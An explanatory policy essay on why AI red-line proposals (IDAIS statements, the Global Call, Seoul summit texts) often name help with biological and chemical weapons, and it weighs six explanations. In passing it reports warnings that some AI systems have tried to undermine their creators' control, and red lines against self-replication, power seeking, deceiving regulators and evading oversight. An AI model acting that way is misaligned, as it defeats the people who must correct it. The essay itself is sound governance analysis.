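# Why AI red-line proposals so often name help with biological and chemical weapons

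## What an AI red line is, and what could explain the choice of weapons

An AI red line is a limit that its proposers want nobody to cross under any circumstances. It can restrict what people do with AI systems or what the systems themselves do. Chinese and Western scientists published a short list of red lines after meeting in Beijing in March 2024. Two months later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. In September 2025, a campaign called the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. Most of these proposals concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time.

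Many AI red-line proposals would prohibit AI systems from helping anyone make weapons that kill on a mass scale, especially biological and chemical ones. Such help is called weapons assistance for short.

Governments usually group these weapons under the label CBRN, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Chemical weapons harm through toxic substances, and biological weapons through living organisms or the toxins they produce. Radiological devices, such as the "dirty bomb", expose people to radiation without a nuclear explosion, while nuclear weapons release energy by fission or fusion. The danger that AI adds is called uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift as the extra ability that a non-expert gains from a model compared with public tools alone. Even an alarming answer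 provides no uplift if it only repeats what a search engine would find.

### Triggers and halts

A red line marks a limit but leaves open who must do what as a system approaches it. Drafters therefore add a trigger, a stated condition that obliges someone to act. For example, an invented company, Larkfield AI, might have this rule. If novices using a new model complete a harmless stand-in for weapons work far more often than novices with only a search engine, Larkfield will not release the model. It will also stop training the next one, until outside testers can no longer get that help from the model and the company has secured it against theft.

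The red line behind the rule is that no Larkfield model may help a novice make a biological weapon. The test result triggers the duty. Because that duty includes stopping work, the rule is also a conditional halt.

Real proposals differ on when a developer must stop. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer from a US think tank, uses much the same example, a model that can talk a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. It asks the developer to have safeguards ready and to delay only if they are not, so a company could comply for years without pausing. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls for development or deployment to stop once the capability appears and resume only when safeguards exist.

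Companies write rules like Larkfield's into safety frameworks, which are published policies covering the capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a framework. METR also offers a template, the *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, for developers who have not yet reached the frontier. It includes "chem-bio weapons assistance" among its hazardous capabilities and has a section on halting development and deployment.

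A document can also mention a danger without attaching a duty to it. The Global Call's opening text warns of engineered pandemics in the same sentence as disinformation and mass unemployment, and its organisers add that they endorse no specific red line. Weapons act as a trigger only when a document ties a specific duty to them, as Larkfield's rule does.

### Limits on use and limits on behaviour

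The Global Call's organisers sort their examples into two groups. Limits on use forbid people from doing certain things with AI, such as running mass surveillance or giving a machine the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Limits on behaviour apply to the system itself, which must not do certain things even when its user asks. The organisers place weapons of mass destruction under behaviour. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, does the same, giving the example of a system built to refuse every request for help with biological weapons, whatever its instructions.

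Enforcement also differs between red lines on how people use AI and red lines on how AI systems behave. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other members of a forum council note that penalties for misuse normally come after the fact, as they do for other human conduct. For system behaviour, regulators can also impose design requirements before deployment.

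The weapons line could fall on either side, because it involves both a person who wants a weapon and a system that helps. A drafter can forbid the person to ask, forbid the system to answer, or require the developer to have safeguards in place before releasing a system that is able to answer. The third option is a limit on capability. Unlike a limit on behaviour, it covers a model that refuses every request, because the model still has the ability to help and its refusals may fail. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) frames all six of its proposed triggers as capabilities for use in if-then rules.

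### Is it really the most common line?

The puzzle has two parts. Is weapons assistance really the most common red line, and if so, why?

Help with biological and chemical weapons is one of many proposed AI red lines. In December 2025, 76 experts met in London to discuss which AI risks no one should permit, and The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) sorts their ideas under seven headings. One is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. The others include manipulation and children's safety, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, human rights, and loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system.

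Whether red-line proposals name biological and chemical weapons more often than mass surveillance will depend on whose documents one counts. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes a European Union code of practice that directs developers to assess four risks by default: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The list omits mass surveillance, which would surely come up in a sample of human-rights groups such as Global Partners Digital, whose *Drawing the Line* (2026) calls for red lines against AI that poses unacceptable risks to human rights. A count of company frameworks and a count of rights groups' statements could both be accurate and still give opposite answers.

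The label "CBRN" also makes it harder to count which weapons proposals name. A drafter who uses it names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, even if they had only biology in mind. A fair count therefore has to go by what the duty covers rather than by the acronym.

### Six explanations

People who discuss the red line on weapons usually give four reasons for including it: treaty precedent, political common ground, the scale of the harm, and how easy the harm is to imagine. The record suggests two more reasons, that governments already had offices for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats and that developers can test for this danger and guard against it.

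International conventions have banned biological weapons since 1975 and chemical weapons since 1997. According to The Future Society, participants at the London meeting saw a "unique opportunity" in these treaties because they already draw global red lines around the weapons. Several wanted courts to extend the existing prohibitions to AI rather than negotiate new ones. If treaty precedent explains the choice, red lines should borrow treaty wording or cite the conventions, and nuclear weapons, which have had their own treaty since 1970, should appear as often as biological ones. By the same reasoning, AI help with landmines should also have a red line, since a 1997 treaty bans anti-personnel mines. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, published by Tech Policy Press, complains that AI companies do not answer to the existing regimes. This does not rule out the explanation, because drafters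 can borrow a norm from a treaty even if it does not bind the companies they write for.

Proposals could also name biological and chemical weapons because political rivals can agree on them. The Global Call's organisers describe red lines as the "lowest common denominator on which states can agree", and even rival governments want to avoid disasters that cross borders. If this explanation is right, Republicans and Democrats, like Washington and Beijing, should back the weapons line more firmly than other proposed red lines. Researchers can check that sort of claim. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) coded 44 American and Chinese documents and graded the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak. Researchers would also need to check when the agreement arose, since politicians may have accepted the line because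 it was already widespread. The explanation also fits awkwardly with the American and Chinese presidents' 2024 agreement that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. If agreement were enough to make a red line common, that one should be at least as common as the line on biological and chemical weapons.

AI developers tend to give scale as the reason. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has warned that if many malicious people had "an easy way to kill millions", one of them would eventually do it. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* pairs that warning with a reply from David Manheim, who asks why there is so little terrorism. Karnofsky required his candidate triggers to carry a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion, and he thought the case for the two cyber triggers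 was probably weaker than for some others. If scale drives the choice, we would expect drafters to write thresholds in deaths or dollars, to rank biological weapons above chemical ones because infections spread, and to name loss of control, which some researchers regard as a threat to human survival, at least as often as either.

Red lines may also name weapons simply because weapons are easy to picture. Hyperdimensional's *AI biorisk a dose of reality*, a sceptical newsletter essay, says the bioweapons threat "captured the minds of federal policymakers". Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* points out that people who want to cause harm mostly choose bombs, guns or other tools that are cheaper and more predictable than a pathogen. If red lines focus on pathogens and leave out guns, vividness may be the reason, but so may the scale of harm a pathogen could cause.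 It would help to know whether specialists who understand the practical obstacles worry as much as the public does. If they do, vividness explains less of the choice. Killer robots are also a problem for this explanation, because they are at least as easy to picture as a laboratory.

Existing institutions are another possible explanation, and perhaps a strong one. Defence and security departments had staff and budgets for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats before chatbots became a concern, and a new danger is easier to assign when it fits an existing office. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a group that campaigns on AI risk, notes that two sections of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set out CBRN threats. If this explanation is right, official texts should name all four categories, the work should go to agencies that already did it, and dangers with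 no existing office, such as self-replicating AI, should get attention later. Companies may have hired from the same pool of people. Tech Policy Press describes an Anthropic job advertisement that required at least five years' experience in chemical weapons or explosives defence. The explanation fails if scientists and companies had settled on the red line before those agencies took any part.

The remaining possible explanations are testing and safeguards. Karnofsky wanted each trigger to point towards the hardest test that was practical to run. Weapons assistance suits this because experimenters can give novices a safe task of similar difficulty and see how far they get. Some other proposed red lines are vaguer. One forbids AI to improve itself without human approval, but *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) finds the criteria for meaningful approval unclear. Safeguards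 matter as much as tests. A RAND study, as described in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), calls the risk potentially catastrophic but manageable and offers nine strategies against it. A politician can support a red line against such a risk without opposing AI in general.

However, some doubt that help with weapons is easy to test for. Russell and his co-authors at the World Economic Forum call advice on weapons of mass destruction "difficult to define clearly", because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that uplift studies are hard to run, and that major developers put heightened safeguards on some models because they could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Self-replication may be a better comparison for judging whether testability explains the choice of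 weapons. The OECD post considers it easier to define clearly in technical terms than power-seeking, so if testability decided which red lines were proposed, proposals should often name self-replication too.

Nuclear weapons are a useful check on several of these explanations. If treaty precedent, existing offices or ease of imagining explains the choice, drafters should name nuclear weapons as often as biological ones, since the mushroom cloud is familiar too. The scale explanation doesn't clearly predict whether they would. A nuclear bomb does enormous damage, but Karnofsky worries about weapons that someone with expert advice could make on a modest budget, without materials that are especially hard to obtain. If that is the concern, how much AI helps someone make a weapon matters more than how much damage the weapon does.

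The explanations do not exclude one another, and a drafter may have had several in mind.

| Explanation | What to expect if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty precedent | Red lines borrow treaty wording or cite the conventions; nuclear weapons appear as often as biological ones | Drafters make no use of the treaties; nuclear weapons appear much less often |
| Common ground | Both US parties, and both the US and China, back this line more firmly than its rivals, and did so early | Rival lines have equal backing; agreement came only after the line was common |
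| Catastrophic scale | Thresholds in deaths or damage; biological weapons rank above chemical; loss of control appears at least as often | Far less destructive hazards appear as often; loss of control appears much less |
| Ease of imagining | The public and politicians rank weapons above less vivid dangers, whatever specialists estimate | Specialists worry just as much; other vivid harms get fewer red lines |
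| Existing CBRN offices | Official texts use the four-part category; existing agencies get the work; dangers without an office lag | Scientists and companies settled on the line before those agencies took part |
| Testing and safeguards | Tests and safeguards for weapons are further along than for rivals; hard-to-test dangers are named hazards but seldom operative triggers | Tests settle little; lines that are easier to define, such as self-replication, appear less often |

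## What scientists and campaigners wrote, 2023 to 2026

The scientists' red lines come mainly from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings where senior Chinese and Western researchers draft and sign a joint statement. There have been five so far, the first near Oxford in October 2023 and the latest in London in April 2026. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* came out between the fourth and fifth meetings.

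These texts are good evidence of what people agreed to write, in what order, and who signed. We can infer little from them about motive, because people can accept the same sentence for different reasons, and a published statement doesn't record those reasons.

### Oxford and Beijing

The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the Oxford meeting. According to Tsinghua AIR, the institute Zhang founded at Tsinghua University in Beijing, more than twenty AI scientists and governance experts attended and some signed. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from Russell's research group at Berkeley, lists nineteen signatories.

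They began with misuse, writing that AI systems already produced convincing misinformation and "may soon be capable enough to help terrorists develop weapons of mass ...". They then turned to systems that might escape human control. They did not mention biological or chemical weapons by name.

The Oxford signatories also called for red lines. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy. But the signatories didn't specify the lines, and they mentioned weapons assistance only as a hazard, with no specific duty attached to it.

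The list came five months later, in Beijing. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five entries, in this order:

| Red line | What no AI system should do | Existing law cited |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance | None |
| Power seeking | Act to increase its own power and influence unduly | None |
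| Assisting weapon development | Substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention | The two conventions |
| Cyberattacks | Autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | None |
| Deception | Consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines | None |

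Weapons assistance is third of the five red lines in the IDAIS statement, though press coverage could easily leave a different impression. The Financial Times reported that the scientists had identified red lines "including around the making of bioweapons and launching cyber attacks", and Slashdot repeated the sentence in *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*. That sentence leaves out the first two red lines and narrows weapons of mass destruction to bioweapons. The organisers' own summary lists replication, self-improvement, power seeking and deception before weapons and cyberattacks. The magazine Noema included that summary when it printed a later IDAIS statement as *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

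The scientists listed weapons third rather than first, but this doesn't prove that they ranked weapons third. They called the list non-exhaustive and did not describe it as a ranking, and the deception line had to come last because it refers back to the other four.

The weapons line's wording is more informative than its position, because it is the only line that cites existing law. That gives some support to the treaty explanation. The citation is a little odd, though, because the two conventions bind states, so an AI system cannot strictly violate them. Presumably the signatories meant that no system should help anyone do what the conventions forbid.

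The signatories did not cite the nuclear treaty of 1970, even though "weapons of mass destruction" normally includes nuclear weapons and their statement opens by recalling how scientists and governments averted nuclear war. This may be because the treaty lets five countries, including China and the United States, keep their nuclear arsenals, whereas the conventions ban biological and chemical weapons for every member.

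The weapons line is also the only one about helping people. The other four restrict what a system does itself, including the cyber line, which covers only attacks that a system carries out autonomously. A model could therefore cross the weapons line by helping a weapons designer, but it would not cross the cyber line by helping a human hacker. The word "substantially" also sets a threshold, which brings the weapons line close to the idea of uplift.

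All five red lines carried the same duties. Developers would have to demonstrate convincingly that their systems would not cross them, and governments would bar the development and deployment of systems that did. Weapons assistance therefore triggered specific duties, but so did self-replication and deception.

### The reasons participants gave

The signatories in Beijing gave one reason for the whole list, which was that unsafe AI may pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". The organisers repeated this in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) without explaining any line separately. By their account, the scientists settled the statement on the first day and presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second, and the officials "expressed enthusiasm". This only weakly supports the common-ground explanation,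 because the officials welcomed the statement as a whole, after the scientists had written it. The drafters may, however, have guessed beforehand what officials would accept.

IDAIS lists computer scientists, governance scholars, Chinese AI executives and the philosopher Toby Ord among those who signed in Beijing. None of the signatories lists a post in biology, chemistry or arms control. Weapons specialists may have advised the group, but they don't seem to have been the ones who put weapons on the list of red lines.

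A year after the Beijing meeting, Russell and other members of the World Economic Forum's council came closest to publishing a rule for choosing red lines. Their article for the forum proposed three tests. A red line should be clear enough to measure, the harm should be severe and obviously unacceptable, and the rule should hold everywhere and at all times. They added that compliance should be difficult enough to force better engineering than a simple filter on a model's answers.

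They then listed nine candidates, without advocating any of them as law. Advice on weapons of mass destruction was again third, this time after self-replication and breaking into computer systems. But it was also their first example of a line that falls short of their own tests, because they found it hard to define. Testability is therefore very unlikely to be why they included it. If they had a reason of principle, it was probably that almost everyone condemns such weapons. The article can't settle what happened in Beijing, since a largely different group wrote it a year later.

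Yi Zeng, a Chinese scientist who signed statements in Oxford, Beijing and Venice, and his colleagues, including Guan, argue for red lines to prevent AI from causing existential catastrophe. This argument fits loss of control well, and perhaps engineered pandemics, but it fits chemical weapons badly because a chemical attack could kill a great many people without threatening humanity's survival. The Beijing group named the Chemical Weapons Convention anyway, so existential risk alone does not explain the wording.

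### From Venice to London

In September 2024 the group met in Venice to work out how to enforce the Beijing list, according to the organisers' *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). IDAIS's resulting *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) does not contain the word "weapon". The signatories wrote only of "loss of human control or malicious use" and referred readers to the Beijing statement for examples of red lines.

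The Venice signatories strengthened the red line on weapons assistance by proposing early-warning thresholds, levels of capability that show a model may be nearing a red line. If a model passed such a threshold, a government could forbid further training or deployment until independent experts had approved the developer's safety case, a detailed argument that the system is safe. This would be close to a conditional halt, and it would apply to both weapons assistance and self-replication.

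The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 was about deception. Those who signed its statement warned that some existing AI systems had already shown the ability and inclination to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They asked for safety assurances from developers, behavioural red lines that outsiders could verify, and research into systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Chinese AI safety organisation whose chief executive signed the statement, summarises these requests without mentioning weapons. The organisers' summary doesn't mention weapons either.

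The Chinese side was still concerned about weapons, and the organisers of the IDAIS meeting had probably picked a different topic. Within days, at the World AI Conference in the same city, the head of a major state-affiliated research institute warned that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a partner in the IDAIS meeting, had also worked with Concordia on a risk framework that covers biological and chemical dangers.

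The April 2026 statement from London returned to biology and gave it more space than any earlier statement had given weapons. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists all four founders of the series among the signatories. The signatories asked states to treat cyberattack and biological misuse capabilities as a common threat, and set out six priorities for each. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) includes the text in Chinese and English.

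This time the signatories explained their order. They put cyberattacks first because the potential for harm there was "currently most acute", while biology was following "on a slower timeline". They expected people with minimal resources to gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year. In Beijing, weapons had come before cyberattacks. The signatories based the new order on urgency and did not suggest that a cyberattack would be worse than a pandemic.

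The signatories' sense of urgency also shaped the duties they proposed. They wanted governments and developers to set thresholds for cyber capability, backed by a legal compact, that would trigger testing before release and delay the release. They proposed no such delay for biology, so a developer could meet their requests there and still release its model on schedule. They asked developers to strengthen safeguards and to restrict the most dangerous biological capabilities to vetted users until wider defences had matured. They also proposed giving the authorities early access to systems that might provide serious biological uplift.

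The London text drops much of the Beijing wording. It does not cite the conventions or mention chemical weapons, and it refers to nuclear technology only to recall Chernobyl. The English version also omits the phrase "red line". From the statements alone, a reader would conclude that the scientists' concern had narrowed from weapons of mass destruction in general to biology.

The London signatories justified that concern by arguing that AI was "lowering the floor" for who could do harm and "raising the ceiling" on how much harm they could do. They said capabilities that once required a state's resources were coming within reach of terrorist groups and lone individuals. They pointed to systems that had gone from below to above expert level on relevant biological tasks in two years, although researchers still dispute whether any model has crossed the red line on weapons. Their more self-interested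 argument was that an AI catastrophe could destroy public trust and the benefits that depend on it, much as Chernobyl had crippled the nuclear industry for decades.

Biosecurity specialists were already using some of this language. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (2025), from a US nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, appeared nine months before the London meeting and contains the same image of a rising ceiling and warning about pathogens worse than those in nature. The London group may have borrowed from it, or both may have picked up phrases in common use. Either way, the computer scientists were by then describing the danger much as biosecurity specialists did, which they had not done in Beijing.

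Another meeting that April shows how much the choice of dangers can depend on who organises the discussion. More than a hundred experts met at Asilomar in California for a conference on AI in "the nuclear and biological domains". *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) sets out principles drawn from their deliberations. Biology is the only danger in the titles or aims of both this conference and the London meeting of computer scientists, which paired it with cyberattacks.

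Attention to weapons assistance rose and fell across the five IDAIS statements. The first warned of it in passing, the second made it one of five red lines, the next two left it out, and the fifth devoted half its text to it. Changes in membership probably don't explain this, because Bengio and Yao signed all five.

### The Global Call

The Global Call for AI Red Lines reached a much larger public. Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced it at a high-level United Nations meeting, according to its launch press release (2025). The organisers now count more than 300 prominent signatories and over 90 organisations.

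The signed text of the Global Call lists six dangers, starting with engineered pandemics, and does not mention chemical weapons. The signatories asked for an agreement on red lines but left their content to later negotiation, so signing does not amount to endorsing a red line on help with biological and chemical weapons.

The organisers give ten examples of red lines further down the page, in answers to frequently asked questions, and have revised them since the launch. The 2026 version begins with six limits on use, which cover nuclear command, lethal autonomous weapons, surveillance, impersonation, children's safety and mass persuasion. Four limits on behaviour follow, covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction (eighth overall), self-replication, and systems that nobody could switch off.

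The weapons example would forbid deploying systems that "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction" or that violate the two conventions. It repeats the Beijing text's odd idea that an AI system can violate a treaty, so the organisers very probably adapted that text, which they cite elsewhere on the page. They also changed its scope. "Facilitate" sets no threshold, whereas the Beijing line applied only to a substantial increase in ability. But the weapons example covers only deployment, while their example on self-replication also covers development. Read literally, the weapons example would let a company build a model capable of helping with weapons, provided the company never deployed it.

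In this list of ten examples, the reference to existing agreements no longer distinguishes weapons, because the organisers also cite the US-Chinese agreement on nuclear weapons and a recommendation against mass surveillance adopted by all 193 members of UNESCO. They chose the examples to show limits that "can command broad international consensus", which is the closest they come to giving a reason for including weapons. Several of the other examples also meet that standard.

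Journalists again chose their own examples. Jackson (2025), in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late*, illustrated the proposal with nuclear launch and mass surveillance. A reader who learned about red lines from that article would have had little reason to think of bioweapons first.

Signatories of the Global Call included experts on the weapons themselves. Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Jennifer Doudna co-developed the gene-editing tool CRISPR. But all four IDAIS founders also signed, so the Global Call and the IDAIS statements are not independent evidence of what experts think.

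The organisers also published short comments from eight signatories. Only Ressa mentioned engineered pandemics. The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned of a technology that could "escape our control", and Bengio wrote about the race towards more autonomous systems. Üzümcü, who knows more about chemical weapons than almost anyone on the list, did not mention them and wrote instead of "serious and potentially irreversible damages to humanity".

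## What companies and governments signed at the Seoul summit

Two months after the scientists met in Beijing, South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the AI Seoul Summit, which produced two agreements that people often confuse. On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to stop work on a model in extreme cases but did not name weapons or any other danger. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which named chemical and biological weapons but included no promise to halt work on a model.

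Both texts built on the Bletchley Declaration, which governments had signed at the first summit in the series, in England in November 2023.

| | Bletchley Declaration | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Seoul Ministerial Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU, including China | 16 companies, including China's Zhipu | 27 countries and the EU, without China |
| Dangers from frontier models | Misuse and loss of control in general; cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation in particular | None named | Help with chemical or biological weapons; evading human oversight |
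| Thresholds | None | Each company sets its own | Ministers hope to develop proposals |
| Duty to stop | None | Yes, if safeguards cannot keep risk below the company's threshold | None |

### The companies' commitments

The sixteen companies that signed included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. According to AGORA's archive copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, due in Paris in February 2025.

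In its framework, a company would set thresholds at which it considered severe risks intolerable unless adequately reduced. It would explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of situations that would pose such a risk. If a model reached a threshold, the company would continue only if it judged that safeguards kept the remaining risk below that threshold. If no safeguards could do that, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

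In that promise, each company agreed to halt under certain conditions, but each chooses its own conditions. Larkfield, the invented company with the rule about novices, could have signed and then set thresholds only for cyberattacks, as long as it explained the choice. Signatories may also change their approach later if they publish their reasons.

The companies' commitments could still cover biological and chemical weapons indirectly, through treaties. The companies agreed that their thresholds "should align with relevant international agreements" that their home governments had joined. The biological and chemical weapons conventions are obvious candidates, but the companies didn't say which agreements they meant, and human rights treaties would presumably qualify too.

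Not specifying the dangers probably made it easier to collect signatures. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, quotes 25 politicians, executives and researchers, none of whom mentions weapons. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, listed misinformation, data security, bias and keeping humans in the loop among the most pressing concerns. Yi Zeng, who had signed the Beijing statement, wanted thresholds for human control. Some of these people might have been less happy with a shared list headed by bioweapons.

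Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, welcomed the commitments as an agreement to set "red lines", by which she meant the points at which development becomes unacceptably dangerous without adequate safeguards. The companies had not used that phrase, and they had not yet set any red lines in her sense.

### The ministers' statement

The ministers were more specific about the dangers. In paragraph 1.3 of the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they recognised that severe risks could come from a model able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or their means of delivery. In paragraph 1.4, they added models that could evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or replicating and adapting without human approval.

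Unlike paragraph 1.4, paragraph 1.3 also cites existing law. The ministers affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the two weapons conventions, human rights law and Resolution 1540, a 2004 UN Security Council decision that obliges states to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors. The ministers probably wrote about non-state actors because of this resolution, whereas the Beijing scientists had opposed AI help for anyone. As in Beijing, weapons were the danger linked to existing law. This supports the treaty explanation better than the Beijing list did, because the Seoul signatories represented governments that the law binds.

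The ministers named only two of the four CBRN categories, so their statement fits less well with the idea that existing CBRN offices put weapons on the list. They left out nuclear weapons even though Resolution 1540 covers them, perhaps because they thought AI would make less difference there. Nuclear weapons would also have been an awkward subject for this group, which included several nuclear-armed states. Two of the signatories, India and Israel, have never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

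Some of the ministers' wording is close to the Beijing list. Both groups cited the two conventions, mentioned deception, and objected to replication without "explicit human approval". But the ministers put weapons first and left out power seeking and cyberattacks. The scientists had put replication first and weapons third. The ministers' officials may have worked from the Beijing text, or both groups may have used phrases already common among AI safety researchers.

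### What had changed since Bletchley

At Bletchley, governments said in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) that they were especially concerned about risks "in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology". They did not mention weapons or cite a weapons treaty. Six months later in Seoul, ministers changed the dangers they named, replacing biotechnology with biological weapons, adding chemical weapons and dropping cybersecurity. Treaty precedent could explain all three changes, since the two conventions ban biological and chemical weapons but no treaty similarly banned cyberweapons.

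Thresholds had also come up at Bletchley, but separately from weapons. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records a suggestion that models above a certain capability should have to pass through "gates", with developers proving them safe before deployment. This was one of eight sets of more ambitious ideas that participants agreed to revisit at later summits. One of the eight concerns interference in elections, but none concerns weapons. In Seoul, ministers linked thresholds to weapons by naming weapons as a severe risk and planning thresholds for severe risks.

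The ministers did little more than plan, writing that they would work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, said companies would set levels of risk beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would set levels at which risks become severe. A government could therefore decide that a model posed a severe risk and still let the developer release it with safeguards.

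### Why weapons came first

The ministers listed weapons before loss of control, but they described both dangers as severe and didn't present the order as a ranking. No public account of the drafting seems to explain the order.

The ministers treated the evidence for the two risks differently. They noted the importance of gathering more empirical data on models that can act with little supervision, but made no such request about weapons. They may have thought the weapons risk was better established, or found it easier to defend in a joint statement because the law already condemned the outcome. They did not propose stronger action on weapons, however, and the passage about working with developers on safeguards is in the paragraph on human oversight.

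The host governments may also have influenced the order. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) drew on a workshop with organisers of the earlier summits. It concluded that the first summits had benefited from hosts with expertise in the safety of advanced AI, and that the format relied heavily on hosts to secure commitments. The British hosts gave weapons prominence. The opening bullet point of the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that nations would work on thresholds for severe risks, "including in building biological and chemical weapons". Loss of control appeared further down.

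China had signed the Bletchley Declaration and took part in the ministers' discussions in Seoul, but The Independent reported that it did not sign their statement. Nothing in the public record supports the conclusion that China objected to the weapons paragraph. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* considers China's absence from another text, the Seoul Declaration by national leaders. It calls the reason "not entirely clear" and suggests that China may be reluctant to join schemes it regards as Western-centred. According to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, China was invited only to the ministers' meeting, which is a simpler explanation for its absence from the leaders' declaration but doesn't explain why it did not sign the ministers' statement. Brazil and Ireland had also signed at Bletchley and did not sign the ministers' statement, though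 the EU's signature may have been enough for Ireland.

### How news reports blurred the two texts

CNBC reported on 21 May that the companies' frameworks would include red lines for intolerable risks, among them automated cyberattacks and "the threat of bioweapons". The companies had named neither danger. Newsio's *Tech giants pledge AI safety commitments* (2024) republished CNBC's report, and VCPost's *'Kill Switch' for AI to be Implemented by Tech Giants* (2024) repeated the claim, crediting CNBC.

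CNBC can't have mixed up two published documents, because the ministers did not sign theirs until the next day. An official may have offered bioweapons as an example, or the reporter may have remembered them from earlier warnings. Either way, bioweapons had already become a standard example of an intolerable AI risk. This is only weak evidence that weapons are easy to picture, since other reporters pictured something else. Sloan (2024), in *Tech companies have agreed to an AI 'kill switch'*, wrote in Fortune that the same agreement was meant to prevent "Terminator-style risks".

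Several reports used the phrase "kill switch", including one in SecurityWeek that named no particular danger. The phrase was also misleading, because it suggests a device for turning off a running system, but the companies had promised not to develop or deploy a model in the first place.

Coverage of the ministers' statement added to the confusion. The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024) described a joint pledge by countries and technology firms on 22 May, then quoted the weapons wording, which only the countries had signed. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* treated the documents separately, but under a headline that 27 nations and the EU would "set red lines".

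No company or government agreed in Seoul to halt any model that helps people make bioweapons, though a reader of several such reports could easily conclude otherwise. If one of the sixteen companies found that its new model gave novices substantial help with a biological weapon, it would have to stop only if its own framework set a threshold for that kind of help and its safeguards could not bring the risk back below it. The ministers did not promise to do anything in that situation. Their statement names weapons assistance as a hazard, but neither it nor the companies' commitments make such assistance a trigger for action.

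### Paris and New Delhi

Only some of the companies fully met their Paris deadline. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN agency for digital technologies, cites a civil society tracker that rated six firms as having fully met the commitments, four as having partly met them and six as having fallen short. MLex (2025) reported that four more companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai, signed up shortly before the summit. None of the twelve companies on METR's list of published frameworks is Chinese.

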